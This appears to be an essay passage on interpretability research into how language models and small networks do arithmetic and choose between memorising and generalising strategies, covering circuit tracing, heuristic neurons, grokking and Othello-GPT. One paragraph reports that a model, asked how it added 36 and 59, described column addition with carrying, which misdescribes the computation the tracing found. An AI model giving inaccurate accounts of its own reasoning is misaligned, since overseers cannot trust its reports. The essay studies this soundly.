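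The model works on the size of the sum and its last digit in parallel, rather than carrying the one as a child would.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the model picks out | One number near 36, one near 60 | One number ends in 6, one ends in 9 |
| What it concludes | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85 and 95, which are 7 and 3 away, so the answer is 95. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer.

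In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed parts of this process. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which kept the rough size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. That match may be partly luck, because without the features for "ends in 9" the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give 92. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit.

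Claude's addition is better described as one strategy with two parts than as a blend of two strategies. The two paths are separable and both contribute to a single answer, but neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" is by itself an answer to 36 + 59. The estate agent who blended a rule with a memory, by contrast, could have valued the house by either method alone.

A better candidate for a blend is the model's answer to "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and a shortcut at the same time. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route can therefore determine the answer, and shortcuts can too if the model has seen similar sentences often enough. The experiment does not measure how much each route normally contributes,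 because the researchers set the strength of the California features.

The model has apparently memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and the last-digit path relies on this. That does not make its addition lean, because the model uses the same feature in different contexts. The feature is active when the model predicts the end of an astronomical observation that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to produce the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. A child who adds in columns also recalls 6 + 9 from memory, and her method is still abstract because it works whatever the numbers stand for.

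When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the tracing found the same two paths as before. Beger and colleagues could check only whether a stated rule fitted a model's answer. This explanation fits perfectly but misdescribes how the answer was computed, probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way.

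### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's preference for correct answers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the model's score for every number in that range.

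Several such patterns can single out one number. Suppose four neurons respond to 226 − 68. The first boosts numbers from 150 to 180, which gives 31 candidates. The second boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, which narrows the candidates to six: 153, 158, 163, 168, 173 and 178. The third boosts even numbers, and the fourth boosts numbers from 140 to 165. The only number that all four boost is 158. Real neurons raise the scores of some numbers without eliminating the rest, so the model can often get the right answer even if one neuron is removed.

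Nikankin and colleagues tested this by disabling all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They then disabled neurons for many of the patterns that applied to a particular problem. In the model Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the model had also stored whole sums elsewhere, it should still have answered some of them correctly.

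The researchers conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Their evidence against memorisation is good. Among numbers below 1,000, nearly 26,000 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responds to all of them is not storing the answer to any one of them. But no neuron represents subtraction in general either, and the combined scores are not guaranteed to favour the right number. The analysis also covers only numbers that the model processes as a single unit, up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B, whereas someone who has learned to subtract in columns can handle numbers of any length.

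A bag of heuristics is therefore abstract over a limited range, and it looks more like a graded competence than a mixture. The errors support this. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more of its neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so it did not lack heuristics for them. But in total those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The model seems to have done the same thing on both sets of problems, with different degrees of success.

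Researchers still disagree about how to describe such findings. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts evidence that models add by heuristics, such as Nikankin and colleagues', with evidence that they use more structured, algorithmic mechanisms. It lists Lindsey and colleagues' paper as evidence of the latter. Yet Ameisen and colleagues, who traced the same addition in the same model, think their results broadly agree with the "bag of heuristics" account. Both sides can accept the same description of the circuit and still disagree about whether to call it an algorithm.

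### The same sum in words and code

A model may solve a problem in one form and fail at it in another. Llama-3-8B gets 97 per cent of one set of multiplications right when they are written as Python code, 75 per cent in ordinary symbols, and 65 per cent as word problems. The model could be using a different method for each form, which would be a mixture across conditions, or a single method that works less reliably in some forms.

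Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) looked for the neurons that mattered most in each form of arithmetic problem and found a compact set common to all three forms. In the later layers, these shared neurons alone preserved most of the model's preference for correct answers in every form if the set was large enough, and removing them quickly destroyed that preference. So the model does much of its arithmetic with the same neurons, whatever the problem looks like. However, on average, only 31 per cent of these neurons matched exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three forms.

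The most striking result is weaker evidence for a shared method than it seems. The researchers took sums that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They infer that the failures came from the state of one shared mechanism, not from the use of a different one. But by the layers containing those neurons, the answer has already begun to form in the successful run. The copied activity may therefore have supplied the answer itself, which would correct the failure whatever method the model had used. The removal experiments are better evidence for a shared method.

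### Memorising and generalising during training

Tracing a finished model shows only what it does, whereas researchers who train small networks from scratch can watch one strategy replace another. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a well-known case from 2023, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13.

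The network soon got every training sum right but most new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation and to add the rotations. Nanda and colleagues measured how well memory and rotation each worked alone at different points in training. They removed the rotation mechanism to test memory, and removed everything else to test rotation.

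The rotation mechanism had developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the network's memorised answers. For part of its training, then, the network contained two strategies, each able to produce a complete answer. This is the clearest case of coexistence in a network, and a test of accuracy on new sums would not have revealed it.

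Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy a network will favour. In one of their tasks, a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. During training, the balls come from one of a fixed set of urns. A memorising predictor treats the balls as coming from one of those urns and infers which. A generalising predictor allows for any urn and estimates its contents from the draws so far.

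Suppose a network trained on only two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20, and it has now seen six red balls and four blue. The memorising predictor is fairly sure that this is the first urn, and gives red a 76 per cent chance. The generalising predictor gives it 58 per cent. Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction P as a weighted average of the memorising prediction M and the generalising prediction G:

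$$P = wM + (1-w)G, \qquad \log\frac{w}{1-w} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

With w at 0.5, the network would give red a 67 per cent chance. N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔC is how much more complicated memorising is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and comparing the file sizes.

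The formula implies that three things move the weight:

- **Variety.** More urns make memorising more complicated, so the network generalises. Pigeons trained on hundreds of pictures showed the same tendency.
- **Training time.** With a moderate number of urns, networks first generalise and later memorise, because the better fit eventually outweighs the extra complexity.
- **Size.** Wider networks memorise more, as if complexity cost them less.

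In the two-step task, w partly measured whether people had understood the instructions, so estimated weights deserve suspicion. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that worry well by fixing both predictors in advance and not choosing a new w for each network. They fitted three numbers, α, γ and a third inside ΔC, across 11 training runs, and the formula also predicted the behaviour of networks under conditions they had not used for fitting. In a task about straight-line relationships, it accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions.

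However, the researchers did not look inside the networks. A network whose predictions match a weighted average of two predictors might have a single mechanism that changes gradually during training, rather than two predictors and an averaging step. Most of the networks also behaved much like one predictor or the other, and the change between them was rapid, so a real compromise appeared only in a narrow range of conditions.

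The formula may also help explain why Nanda's network ended up generalising while many of the urn networks memorised. The rotation method gets every training sum right, so memorising is no more accurate, and the network should settle on the simpler method. With the urns, a network that has memorised the exact contents of each one predicts better than one that generalises. But the formula would not explain why Nanda's network memorised first.

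### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that strategies can help each other as well as compete, whereas a weighted average suggests two separate strategies competing for control. They trained a two-layer network to label a handwritten character after showing it two labelled characters, one of which was another example of the same character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either get the label from the examples it had just seen or remember it from earlier training.

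To test whether the network relied on the examples or on memory, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that relies on the examples gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the old one. Early in training, the network followed the examples. Later it mostly gave the old label, and in between it sometimes gave one and sometimes the other.

The final strategy, however, used the examples as well as memory. If the correct label did not appear among the examples, the network was hardly better than chance. It used memory to choose between the labels that did appear, so it was both remembering and reading, as parts of a single procedure.

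The two strategies shared most of the network's second layer, and the change from one to the other took place in the first. Singh and colleagues showed this by replacing the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training. The swap made little difference to the behaviour of versions saved after an initial period of training. They then trained new networks on a task that could only be solved by reading the examples. Networks trained from scratch learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had ended up using the memory strategy. However, a network that had fully developed the memory strategy never started to rely on the examples, even when training allowed it.

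This makes mixtures harder to find by ablation. Damage to the second layer would impair both strategies, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that there was only one. Russin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing that ranking and chaining depended on different mechanisms in their neural networks, which is good evidence of two strategies. Failing to find such a separation would be poor evidence that a network uses only one.

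### Whether a patchwork can understand

Beckmann and Queloz draw on findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it represents different descriptions as referring to the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it also represents facts about how things are related and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts, as Nanda's network did.

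In their view, a model may reach the highest level on one task and rely on crude word statistics for another, or do both within one task. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task rather than whether language models understand.

Their example of the middle level is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of the whole board from the network's activity. When they altered this internal board, the network chose moves that were legal only in the altered position. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler heuristics take less computation once few squares are left. If so, Othello-GPT uses different strategies under different conditions, but that explanation is still a hypothesis.

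On the opposing, deflationary view, language models only match statistical patterns in text, and nothing in them counts as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this objection that compares language models to climate models. A climate model simulates jet streams, and someone with the right knowledge could identify them in its numbers, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. According to the objection, we have no more reason to think that Othello-GPT understands its board.

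They reply that the network stores the board in a simple, readable form that somewhat resembles the board's actual layout, and that this stored board affects its moves. The effect on moves does not answer the objection, because changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. The readable form is a better answer, though it is not obvious why it should matter that we can read it. Nikankin and colleagues also cite evidence that Othello-GPT picks its moves with many heuristics, so even its simple representation of the board may depend on a loose collection of heuristics.

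The patchwork is a weak reason to deny that models understand. Siegler's children often guessed or recalled an answer even though they knew how to count up from the larger number, and nobody concluded that they did not understand addition. The patchwork does make it unsafe to infer understanding from a right answer, since any of the mechanisms may have produced it. It also makes the highest level harder to apply. Llama3-8B can discuss arithmetic at length but apparently adds with thousands of narrow heuristics. If principled understanding requires a compact rule, Llama3-8B has less of it than Nanda's tiny network, which has such a rule but can do nothing except modular addition.

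### From mechanism to strategy

These explanations are incomplete even for the models the researchers studied. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. In a smaller test model, the substitute built from features predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest words. The method also does not explain how attention heads move information, which it takes as given. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that the models may divide up numbers in ways people would not notice.

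The tasks are also small: two-digit sums, coloured balls and handwritten characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama 3 models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may add differently and usually have a chain of thought. A model that writes out a long calculation could use narrow heuristics for each step and a fully general method for the calculation as a whole.

When several mechanisms work in parallel, ablation can fail to detect one that the model uses. If one mechanism can produce the answer alone, removing another leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model normally uses both.

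Better tools could solve many of these problems, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as a strategy and supply the strategies and their predictions, as they do with behaviour. A complete list of Llama3-8B's neurons and connections would not show whether it adds in one way or three thousand. Russin and colleagues could interpret their interventions because they already had two strategies with opposite predicted distance effects. Without such predictions, two researchers can trace the same path through a network and disagree about whether they have found a rule.
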